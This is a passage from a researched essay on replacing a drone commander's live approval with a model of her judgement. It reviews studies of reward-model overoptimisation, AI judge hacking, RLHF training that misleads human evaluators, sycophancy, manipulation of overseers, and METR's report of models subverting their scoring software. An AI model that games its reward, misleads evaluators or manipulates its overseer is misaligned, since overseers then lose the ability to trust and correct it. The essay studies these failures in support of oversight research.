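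Accuracy about a group doesn't guarantee accuracy about an individual, or the reverse, and which one matters depends on the system's design. Group accuracy may be enough for a learned reward model, because its scores represent a pool of raters. It isn't enough when an army presents a model's prediction of approval as the commander's own judgement. Evidence that the model reproduces the approval rate of similar officers on similar missions doesn't show whether it can predict which strikes that commander would refuse.

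In the 19 studies, the twins' average answer also differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the typical error was about as large as a researcher would make by asking only ten people.

### How stable people's moral judgements are

Survey answers about politics may not be a good guide to life-and-death decisions, which some researchers have studied more directly. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants, 30 in one study and 82 in another, answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the questions, changing the order of the patients or their details to make the repetition harder to notice.

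In one of these, patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week, and had waited two years longer. A was of normal weight and looked after two elderly relatives, while B was overweight and looked after one. About 63% of the choices went to A, and on average people departed from their own usual choice 14% of the time. That rate was 10 to 18% across all the controversial cases in both studies, and 1% or less in the larger study's uncontroversial cases.

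In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. People who took longer to answer tended to make slightly less stable choices, so the changes weren't just due to careless clicking.

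This is a problem for a model of the commander. In the uncontroversial kidney cases, more than 99% of choices went to the same patient, so a model of any participant would have predicted another participant's choices as well as a model of that person. Participants disagreed with each other mainly in the controversial cases, where they also changed their own answers. If decisions about strikes are similar, the commander will be less consistent in the cases where the army most wants her own judgement than in those where any competent officer would agree with her. She may well be more consistent than these participants, who were members of the public deciding about invented patients.

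Keswani and colleagues also trained a model on each participant's answers. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasons both shifted a lot than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, the models usually became less accurate as more questions passed since training, even though the study lasted only about two weeks. The models were simple, and a better one might predict some of the shifts, but it couldn't predict random changes.

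It is also unclear which answers a model should follow when a person's answers change. Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues argue that we can't tell which from a record of choices alone. The same is true of the commander's log. If she refused fewer strikes in her second year, she may have learned to read the video better or started watching it less carefully, and a model trained on the log will copy the change in either case.

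### Copying medics in DARPA's programme

DARPA took the idea for its In the Moment programme from medical imaging. Experts who mark the boundary of something in a scan draw slightly different lines, so researchers accept an algorithm's line if it falls within the range of the experts' lines. The programme tries to apply the same test to battlefield triage.

To compare medics with algorithms, the researchers first had to describe how medics differ. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew up a list of attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, then presented scenarios in which each option shows a high or low level of an attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) lists these attributes as protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. In one scenario, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the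 thief's injuries are worse. An ordinary language model treats the thief first. After researchers set it to high moral desert, it treats the other person first because of their greater "moral merit".

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one team measured the likeness between a medic and an algorithm. They studied two attributes: how far someone tries to save as many lives as possible, and how much weight they give to patients' quality of life afterwards. Each medic answered a series of hard cases, and the team turned the answers into a probability distribution showing how often the medic leans each way and how strongly. They did the same for the algorithm and compared the two with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

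JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and D measures how poorly M describes each one. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if a medic favours the larger group of casualties in 30% of cases and the algorithm does so in 70%, the divergence is about 0.12.

This divergence score compares tendencies, not individual decisions. Suppose a medic favours the larger group in three cases out of ten, and the algorithm does so in a different three. The divergence is 0, although they disagree about six of the ten cases. Such a score might reasonably help an officer choose a deputy with a similar outlook. It doesn't show that the deputy would have made the same decision about a particular casualty, which is what fidelity means for the commander's model.

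### Whether medics would delegate

The first trials gave mixed results on whether likeness makes medics more willing to delegate. In one trial with 32 medics (doctors, nurses and paramedics), likeness didn't significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues attributed this partly to having only about 12 questions per attribute, when they had estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. In the next study they made the scenarios clearer, and likeness predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. They then developed a new way of calculating the profiles and rescored the same study, and likeness predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Because they devised the new method after a disappointing result, the rescored finding is weak evidence until a new trial confirms it.

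CACI, the company DARPA chose to run the evaluation, has results from another trial, with 64 military medical staff. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on four attributes: whether a medic favours patients who weren't to blame for the situation, favours members of their own unit, protects themselves from danger, and searches for more casualties rather than staying with the ones they have. Likeness again predicted trust, but the correlation was small, at about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the ratings.

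The result on delegation looks much stronger, but it measures only a preference between two options. Participants had to choose between an algorithm set to resemble them and an ordinary one, and they chose the one that resembled them 85% of the time. Because they could not reject both, some may have wanted to delegate to neither.

What the participants thought they were judging also matters. Cohn and colleagues didn't tell theirs whether a decision-maker was a person or a machine. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, used DARPA's methods with military medics in October 2025. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that the medics learned only after the exercise that they had been dealing with AI. Withholding this is sensible if the aim is to isolate the effect of likeness. But it means that the medics expressed trust in what they took to be an unnamed colleague who shared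 their priorities, and some might have answered differently if they had known it was AI.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim of the second phase, which began in April 2025, as "human-off-the-loop delegation" in high-stakes fields. The trials so far don't justify such delegation. They suggest that people like decision-makers who resemble them, but provide little evidence about how the patients would fare.

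One example is the attribute of favouring one's own unit. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. In the British trial, the question arose only between patients with comparable injuries, where the medic has to break a tie. But an algorithm that has learned this preference from a medic could apply it beyond such cases, and the medic might trust the algorithm more because it shares the preference.

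### The simulated commander

The Chinese "virtual commander", from a team led by Jia Chenxing, sounds closest to the model of the drone commander. Chen reported that it mirrors a human commander "in all ways", but the team's own description is more modest. The abstract of Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, presents a framework and designs for modelling a commander's thinking and behaviour, drawing on a theory of how experienced people decide in practice. The team wanted to run war games without a person in the loop, because the simulated headquarters in existing games couldn't make intelligent decisions.

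The paper doesn't mention any comparison between the program's decisions and a real officer's. The likeness is therefore only what the designers were aiming for, and it provides no evidence of how faithfully a machine can copy a general. That may not matter much for a war game, because the players need a plausible opponent but not a copy of a particular person.

### Rare cases and long reflection

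All of these studies report averages over many questions, which are a poor guide to how a model handles rare cases. Suppose the commander's log has 2,000 requests, of which 20 involve something unusual, such as an ambulance or a man who may be trying to surrender. A model could get all 20 wrong and still agree with her 99% of the time. Even if the model were tested separately on those 20 and got them all right, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For a kind of case that has never happened, there is no recorded decision to compare with the model's.

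Engineers can invent such cases and ask the commander about them, as the triage researchers did, but people may not do what they say they would. McVay and colleagues offer some reassurance, because medics' answers to written questions predicted their behaviour in a virtual-reality emergency, including the order in which they treated casualties. Virtual reality is closer to a battlefield than a questionnaire is, but no lives are at risk in it. The money games suggest that a model can learn what people say about themselves without learning how they behave when they have something to lose.

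Christiano's test also requires verdicts that people reach after long deliberation, but these studies collected immediate answers. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took a median of about seven seconds to answer a controversial case. Repeating the question two weeks later produces another quick answer, so even a participant who answers the same way every time might change her mind after thinking about it for an afternoon.

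A model trained on a person's quick answers could be closer to her considered verdict than her own quick answer is, because it would be less affected by her occasional lapses. It could also be further away, if it had learned a habit that she would reject after a few hours' thought. An army could find out which by running Christiano's test on old requests, but the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested.

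## How a model of the overseer fails when other systems are optimised against it

A model can match the commander's decisions on a thousand old requests and still judge the next thousand badly if the software that writes the requests has learned from the model's answers. Engineers train the targeting software to send requests that the model will approve, because a refused request wastes a drone's time over the road. This training can lead to bad strikes even if nobody wants them, because it rewards anything that raises the approval rate, including exploiting the model's mistakes as well as better targeting.

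Researchers usually study this failure by training chatbots against a learned reward model or an AI judge, then checking with a more trustworthy measure whether the answers have improved.

### Selection on error

Suppose the targeting software finds 100 possible strikes tonight and sends only the one that the model scores highest. Each strike's score is its true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen strike will score about 3.5 on average, but its true value will average only about 1.8. The model is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all 100 strikes, but the chosen strike probably came top partly because the model overrated it.

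Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors like these. When the averages are zero:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the true values and the errors have equal variances, half of the winning score is real. If better training halved the standard deviation of the errors, 80% of the score would be real. In either case the winner is still better than a typical strike, and choosing from more candidates would improve it further. Errors of this kind make the chosen strike worse than its score indicates, but they never make it harmful to choose by score.

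Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model does become harmful in practice. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model to stand in for human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to check the results. The scores from the small models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

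They measured this for two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The true gain R followed a different curve in each case:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those the original model would give. The constant α reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain from best-of-n selection would peak at about 150 answers and disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve after examining values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it by testing values up to 60,000.

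Larger reward models and more data both helped. The usual precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The normal distribution in the example matters because it makes huge errors extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of insurance losses, where one disaster can outweigh a year of small claims. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than it was at the start. With such errors, if the targeting software sends only strikes with enormous scores, nearly all of them will be ordinary strikes that the model has greatly overrated.

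A penalty on KL divergence may not prevent this. Suppose one report in a million has a feature that adds 100,000 points to its score. If the software learns to send such reports 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 1,000 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 that comes from picking the better of two reports.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But their proof that light-tailed errors are safe also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, which they think is probably false in practice. A score with an upper limit rules out the extreme case. The commander's model has such a limit if its output is the probability that she would approve, though software can still learn to get a probability close to 1 for a bad strike.

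More data from the source person helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no real gain. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and a large reward model again standing in for people, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, doubling the gain achieved with 2,000 comparisons would take 16 trillion comparisons.

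### What happens with newer AI judges

An AI judge that reasons about an answer before giving a verdict can still fail when other systems are optimised against it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school maths problems, rewarding them whenever an AI judge accepted their answer as correct. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of model and judge. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept almost every answer. When Wang instead rewarded answers for being correct, the larger model improved by about five points, so it was capable of learning more than it did from the judges' verdicts.

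A fairly strong judge accepted one answer that correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A busy person might also have missed the error. Within each model family, larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, though all the models in the main experiments were small by current standards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of several sizes to imitate a much larger reference judge. When the judges scored immediately, every language model trained against them became overoptimised, and using larger judges only delayed this. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed much better, because the models trained against them also got high scores from the reference judge.

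When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model they examined most closely had learned to produce text that AI judges rated highly but that didn't do what the user had asked. A different AI judge, used in a public benchmark, missed this too and rated the model above its comparison system about 90% of the time in the creative writing part. So an army that checks the commander's model against a bigger model could find that the two agree closely because the same reports mislead both.

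*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a different result for story writing. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the immediate judges produced better story-writing models, according to a reference model trained on readers' votes. Part of the disagreement may come from how the judges were trained. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on the reference judge's own reasoning, and the judges' advantage disappeared without it. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs only on verdicts, which is also all that the commander's model can be trained on. Their ranking of the two kinds of judge also depends on the reference model they used, and a small follow-up with another one was inconclusive.

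Both experiments suggest that an army can't choose the safest model by testing candidates on the commander's log. The candidate that best matches the commander on old requests may deteriorate the most once the targeting software starts learning from it.

A more promising approach is to help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model on hard maths problems with a weaker model as judge. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When the trained model also played a critic, arguing to the judge that each solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak through much more training. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%. For the drones, the equivalent would be a second program that argues against every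 strike.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every argument by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. An army would have to find such limits by experiment, without known correct answers to check whether they worked.

A live commander makes errors too, and choosing whichever of 100 proposed strikes looks best to her would select for those errors, just as it does with a model. But software can't show her a million drafts overnight, and her errors vary, so a misleading report that gets past her once may fail the next time. A frozen model can give the same wrong answer every time. Oversight by approval is therefore generally vulnerable to selection for the overseer's errors, but this weakness is much easier to exploit when the overseer is a model.

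### What looks good to the source person

Even a perfect model of the commander would reproduce her errors. If a certain kind of report misleads her, it will mislead the model too, and software trained for approval will tend to write more reports of that kind. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Its raters had approved of what they could see. Gao and colleagues' curves don't measure this problem because their study treats the rater's judgement as the truth.

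Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this failure with human evaluators. They trained language models against imitations of human judgement, then gave people a few minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The tasks were answering questions about a long story and writing programs. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share that were correct hardly rose. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

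These figures now look unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog. The code had cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model wasn't given the story. When they gave both models the full text and made some other changes, including using a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people.

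Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their repair also shows that this incentive is strongest when the judge can't see the evidence, because it can then only reward answers for sounding right. Letting the judge check the story makes being right a good way to earn approval. What the commander's model receives therefore matters a great deal. If it receives only a summary by the targeting software, it is in the same position as the reward model that wasn't given the story. The commander would be no better informed if she read only the summary, but she could ask for the video or telephone the scout.

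Flattery is another way to win approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same chatbot that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. About 400 people then used the chatbots to discuss politics or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others.

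However, people didn't rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. A reward model trained on these ratings would teach a chatbot to avoid plain disagreement, but not necessarily to grovel. Stronger pressure did produce grovelling in GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

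Agreement can also make people worse at noticing that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points among people who received only examples that fitted their guess, and fell by 20.6 points among those who received examples against it. Confirming feedback also made people less likely to find the rule. An ordinary GPT chatbot raised confidence by 5.4 points, not significantly different from the effect of deliberate confirmation.

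In the drone case, flattery could simply mean opening a report by agreeing with the commander's last assessment of the road. If she approved such reports slightly more often, that pattern will be in her log, and the targeting software can learn to open every report that way.

The commander had these faults before the model did, so they don't count against the model in particular. If someone warns her about the flattering reports, she may be more careful the same day, whereas engineers have to retrain the model to change it. But once they have removed the fault and tested the result, it should stay removed, while the effect of a warning may wear off.

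### Cases that the source person never judged

Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because of distribution shift, where the optimised language model gives answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any a rater had seen. Gao and colleagues had noticed this with real chatbots.

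The targeting software can produce new cases in the same way. Suppose the commander's log contains no requests to strike two vehicles at once, because analysts never sent her one. The software tries pairing a truck that the model would reject with a rocket launcher that it would approve, and the model approves the pair. The software then looks for more such pairs. The model's answers about them have almost no basis in the commander's decisions, but they look exactly like its other answers.

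One remedy is to keep asking the overseer for new judgements. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, retraining the reward model k times on fresh judgements of the language model's current outputs adds βd log k to the true gain. This relies on simplifying assumptions, and the gain can't keep growing indefinitely. The formula implies that ten rounds would let the optimisation go ten times as far before the true score peaked, and that a thousand rounds would let it go a thousand times as far, which is not credible. But the result does support Christiano's reason for taking the training cases of counterfactual oversight from actual use.

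The model could also return a case to the person when it is uncertain how they would decide. The most general mathematical treatment of this approach is *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. Their imitator starts with a large collection of candidate descriptions of how a person decides, and weights each one by how well it has predicted the person so far. In each new case, it takes each action with the lowest probability assigned to that action by any candidate that is still reasonably plausible, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

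Suppose two candidates are still plausible when a request about a pair of vehicles arrives. One gives the commander a 90% chance of approving, and the other gives her 30%. The imitator approves 30% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, and asks her the remaining 60%. On an ordinary request, where the candidates might give probabilities of 98% and 97%, it would ask her only 1% of the time.

If one of the plausible candidates describes the commander correctly, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove that an event that would be very unlikely with the commander in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. They also prove that the questions become rarer over time. Both results hold however the surroundings behave and don't require them to reset, which matters for drones because nobody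 can undo a strike.

The proof requires that the candidates include a true description of the person from the start, with enough initial weight that the imitator doesn't discard it too early. For a real commander, the set of candidates would have to be enormous, and no computer could work through it exactly. Practical versions use a handful of trained models and ask the person when the models disagree. But models trained on the same log may all make the same mistake about a pair of vehicles, and because they agree, the system won't ask her.

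She also has to be available to answer the imitator's queries, even at three in the morning. The drone must wait for her answer, and for that strike she is back in the loop in the ordinary sense. The guarantee is also only relative to her own decisions. If she would have approved the pair of vehicles because the report misled her, the imitator may approve it too.

A live overseer hasn't judged the new cases before either, and may judge them badly. But she would probably notice that nobody had ever asked her about striking two vehicles together, and wonder why the software had started to. An ordinary model answers without flagging the request as unusual, so this failure is mainly a weakness of the model rather than of live oversight. Designs that hand unfamiliar cases back to a person can fix it, but they give up some of the automation.

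### Changing what the overseer will say

Software that depends on someone's approval can also raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. For example, instead of a plain report, the drone's software can send the commander a stream of alarming messages that frighten her and make her readier to approve things. Christiano argued in his Arbital essay on approval-directed agents that such an agent would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it only predicts how the overseer would rate each action and takes the highest-rated one.

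| | Rating from the commander as she is | Rating from the commander once alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Send a plain report | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Send alarming messages | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Software that maximises its expected rating predicts 0.8 from the commander if it reports plainly and she stays calm, and 0.9 if it alarms her, because frightened people give higher ratings. It therefore alarms her. An approval-directed agent compares her ratings of both actions in her present state. She rates the plain report 0.8 and the alarming one 0.3, so the agent sends the plain report and gains nothing by frightening her.

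But the agent has to predict whether the commander will be alarmed when she gives the rating. If it expects her to be, it compares 0.5 with 0.9 and sends the alarming messages, which makes the prediction come true. With these numbers, it sends them once it puts the chance of her being alarmed above about 56%. Engineers could avoid this by having the agent predict the rating she would give each action before it was carried out. They would have to make sure that it had learned to predict that rating, and not the one eventually recorded in the ratings file.

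Christiano partly anticipated a more basic objection. He described a procedure for choosing actions, but developers mostly train systems by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever led to high ratings, including any influence on the rater. A system might also develop its own goals while learning to predict approval. Christiano hoped to prevent this by making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too, and said that whether this is realistic is probably the most important question to follow up.

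A model of people's reactions can help to change their minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how much each chatbot reply would shift someone's political opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This made open models more persuasive by an average of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Across the experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In a follow-up with one model, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

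These chatbots had instructions to persuade. But if people whose opinions had shifted then rated answers for a new reward model, it would accurately learn the shifted opinions. We also cannot assume that true claims are more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for true claims than for false ones, although the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

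A system can also interfere with the scoring without influencing the person. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that recent models sometimes got high scores in its tests by exploiting the scoring software or subverting the set-up instead of doing the task. In the drone case, the weapon would receive an approval that neither the commander nor her model had given. Ordinary computer security protects against this, and the army needs it whether the commander or her model is the overseer.

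A model may be a safer overseer than the commander when the risk is persuasion. She can become frightened or grow fond of a system that agrees with her, and a month of skilful reports might change how she sees the whole road. A frozen model that judges each request separately will not change after a thousand alarming messages, though one of them may still mislead it. The model loses this advantage if engineers keep retraining it on her current answers, but that retraining is also the main remedy for distribution shift. They have to decide whether persuasion or distribution shift is the greater danger, which may depend on how much the targeting software communicates with her.

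### Drift

Retraining causes a different problem when the new data comes from the model itself. After a year, most of the recent decisions in the army's records will be the model's approvals, and an engineer who wants a larger training set may include them. Each version then imitates the one before. Suppose each new version agrees with the previous one 99% of the time, and the disagreements are random and independent. After 24 monthly updates, the latest version will agree with the original only about 81% of the time, even though each monthly comparison with the previous version showed 99% agreement.

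*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output first lose the rare parts of the original data. For a model of the commander, those would be requests involving ambulances and people trying to surrender. The changes will be worse than random if the targeting software is also learning from the model, because every bad strike that gets through becomes an example of a strike the commander supposedly approves.

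According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese language model, acts as its own reward model during training. Written criteria guide its scores, which makes it more like a judge applying rules than a copy of a person, but the same model produces the work and evaluates it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a system that repeatedly refined its own output began to exploit its evaluator without being told to.

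The commander's views will change as well, so a frozen model will gradually go out of date. Her views may also move towards the model's, which is a less obvious danger. If she reads its verdicts every week, she may come to regard them as normal and agree with it more often. The audit would record this as an improvement in fidelity, even if the model hadn't changed and her standards had slipped.

Human overseers drift too. An officer who has approved 500 strikes may examine the next one less carefully than the first, and a unit can relax its standards together without anyone deciding to. But nobody trains an officer mainly on her own past approvals. She hears what happened after the strikes and argues with colleagues, and eventually someone with different habits replaces her.

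The army could detect much of the model's drift if it withheld several hundred of the commander's original verdicts from all training and tested every new version of the model on them.

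## How human and modelled overseers perform in experiments and in deployed products

Human commanders also approve bad strikes, so a model of a commander should be compared with how well people actually oversee machines. Researchers have measured people's control over AI systems in simulated hospitals and fires, and how often people catch a coding agent's mistakes. AI companies have also published figures on models that now give approvals that users used to give.

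### A triage experiment with a model of each participant

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) put a simple model of a person's values in charge of decisions and measured how much control the person had. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of intensive care beds. Their 21 participants had no medical background and played a physician in a simulated emergency unit. Sixteen patients arrived in quick succession, and each had to go to one of three intensive care beds, one of six ward beds, or home.

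Every participant first did a round alone. They then said whether a patient's age, sex, family situation and profession should matter when beds are scarce, and software turned the answers into a personal scoring rule. Three more rounds followed in random order. In one, an AI agent gave advice and the participant decided. In another, the two divided the patients between them, and the agent returned close cases to the participant. In the third, the agent decided about every patient, using the participant's rule.

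The rule gives a patient 1 to 3 points for the severity of their symptoms, then adds or subtracts up to one point for fitness and the social factors. A patient needs three points for an intensive care bed, if one is free, and two for a ward bed. If a participant gives priority to women, married people, health workers and older people, a single, 28-year-old male librarian with moderate symptoms and low fitness starts with 2 points, loses 0.8 and is sent home. This is a crude version of collecting values in advance, with official guidelines filling some of the gaps.

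The researchers measured three kinds of control:

- Subjective control was how far participants felt in control and were content with the decisions afterwards.
- Normative control was the share of decisions that followed the guidelines, as judged by an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience.
- Moral control was how well the decisions matched the values the participant had stated.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the rounds, even though the agent followed the guidelines less often and lost more simulated patients when it decided everything. Decisions followed the guidelines 54% of the time overall, and most often when the participant and the agent divided the patients. The published test statistics imply that adherence was about 1.8 standard deviations higher in this arrangement than when the agent worked alone, and about 0.6 higher in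 the advice arrangement. Patient survival was also higher than with the agent alone, by about 1.1 standard deviations when they divided the patients and 1.9 in the advice arrangement.

The agent alone did not differ significantly from the participants alone on either measure. That comparison slightly favours the agent, because the participants always did their solo round first, with no practice. Practice may also explain part of the improvement in the rounds where they worked with an agent.

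The measure of moral control failed, so the experiment can't show whether the agent preserved participants' values. Scores could run from −1 to 1, and the average was close to zero in every round, including −0.14 for the agent that applied the participant's own stated values. Participants' unaided decisions scored −0.02, so what they had said about age or marriage did not predict what they did. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute this to their questions, which asked for opinions in the abstract.

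The study suggests that a model of a person can leave out that person's concern for future patients. The researchers could not confirm it, but they think some participants kept an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient who might arrive later. The agent could not do this, because its rule scored each patient separately and nobody had asked the participants about saving beds.

Participants liked the autonomous round least and reported less moral strain in it. A commander might welcome that relief, but it could also mean she had stopped thinking of the deaths as her concern. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite another study in which medical experts distanced themselves from an agent's decisions even though the researchers had told them to stay critical.

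### Choosing which decisions a person gets

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied agents that keep some decisions and pass the rest to a human. Their 72 participants supervised two agents searching a simulated burning building. At each decision, such as whether to send firefighters in for an injured victim, the agent predicted how people would rate the decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. The researchers had fitted these predictions to ratings from 54 people, so the agents were imitating a group's opinion about which decisions are serious. For what to do, the agents followed firefighting guidelines.

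One agent kept only decisions that scored 3.5 or less, and it passed 71% of all decisions to the participant. The other kept decisions that scored up to 5 and passed 19%. Participants could take back any decision.

Only 38 of them (53%) noticed the difference. Of those, 22 preferred the agent that involved them more, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. A commander could similarly fail to notice that a software update had cut the number of cases reaching her by three-quarters, particularly if the missions kept going well.

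Verhagen and colleagues also scored meaningful human control on five measures: how much control participants felt they had, what they knew about the situation, how well they understood the agent, whether they intervened at the right times, and how responsible they felt. The overall score was the lowest of the five, so a strong sense of control could not make up for a poor understanding of the agent. Scores were modestly higher with the agent that passed on more decisions. Understanding of the agent was the most common weak point, in 39% of cases.

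Part of the difference between the agents came from the scoring. The researchers counted a missed chance to intervene whenever a participant left an agent to make a decision rated above 4.1, and only the more autonomous agent kept such decisions. Participants rescued most of the victims with either agent, so the extra control did not improve the result. That control might still matter to someone who wants a responsible person behind each decision, which the number of rescued victims does not measure.

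Participants also took back more decisions when an agent described the possible consequences of each option than when it gave no extra information or showed how it had calculated the moral sensitivity. With the more autonomous agent, this effect was clearest for the most sensitive decisions. An army that wanted the commander to intervene could therefore warn her that a strike might hit people leaving a mosque, which is more likely to make her look than an approval probability of 91%.

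### What live overseers miss

Both experiments used invented emergencies, where the right decision is often debatable. Programming allows a stricter test, because researchers can plant a mistake and see whether anyone finds it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained a mistake that an automatic check caught, and in two it contained a mistake that the check missed.

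Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes that had a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But only 40 cases included a test of anything the task specifically required. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, since the balance should come to zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the mistake, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant.

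Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between feeling careful, doing visible checks and fixing the mistake. An audit of the commander could easily confuse these. Her screen records might show that she opened the video, zoomed in and spent two minutes on the request, but not whether she looked for the sign that would have changed her mind. Courts face the same difficulty when they ask whether an official's review was real.

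A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so this is a weak result. Success rates also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers planted.

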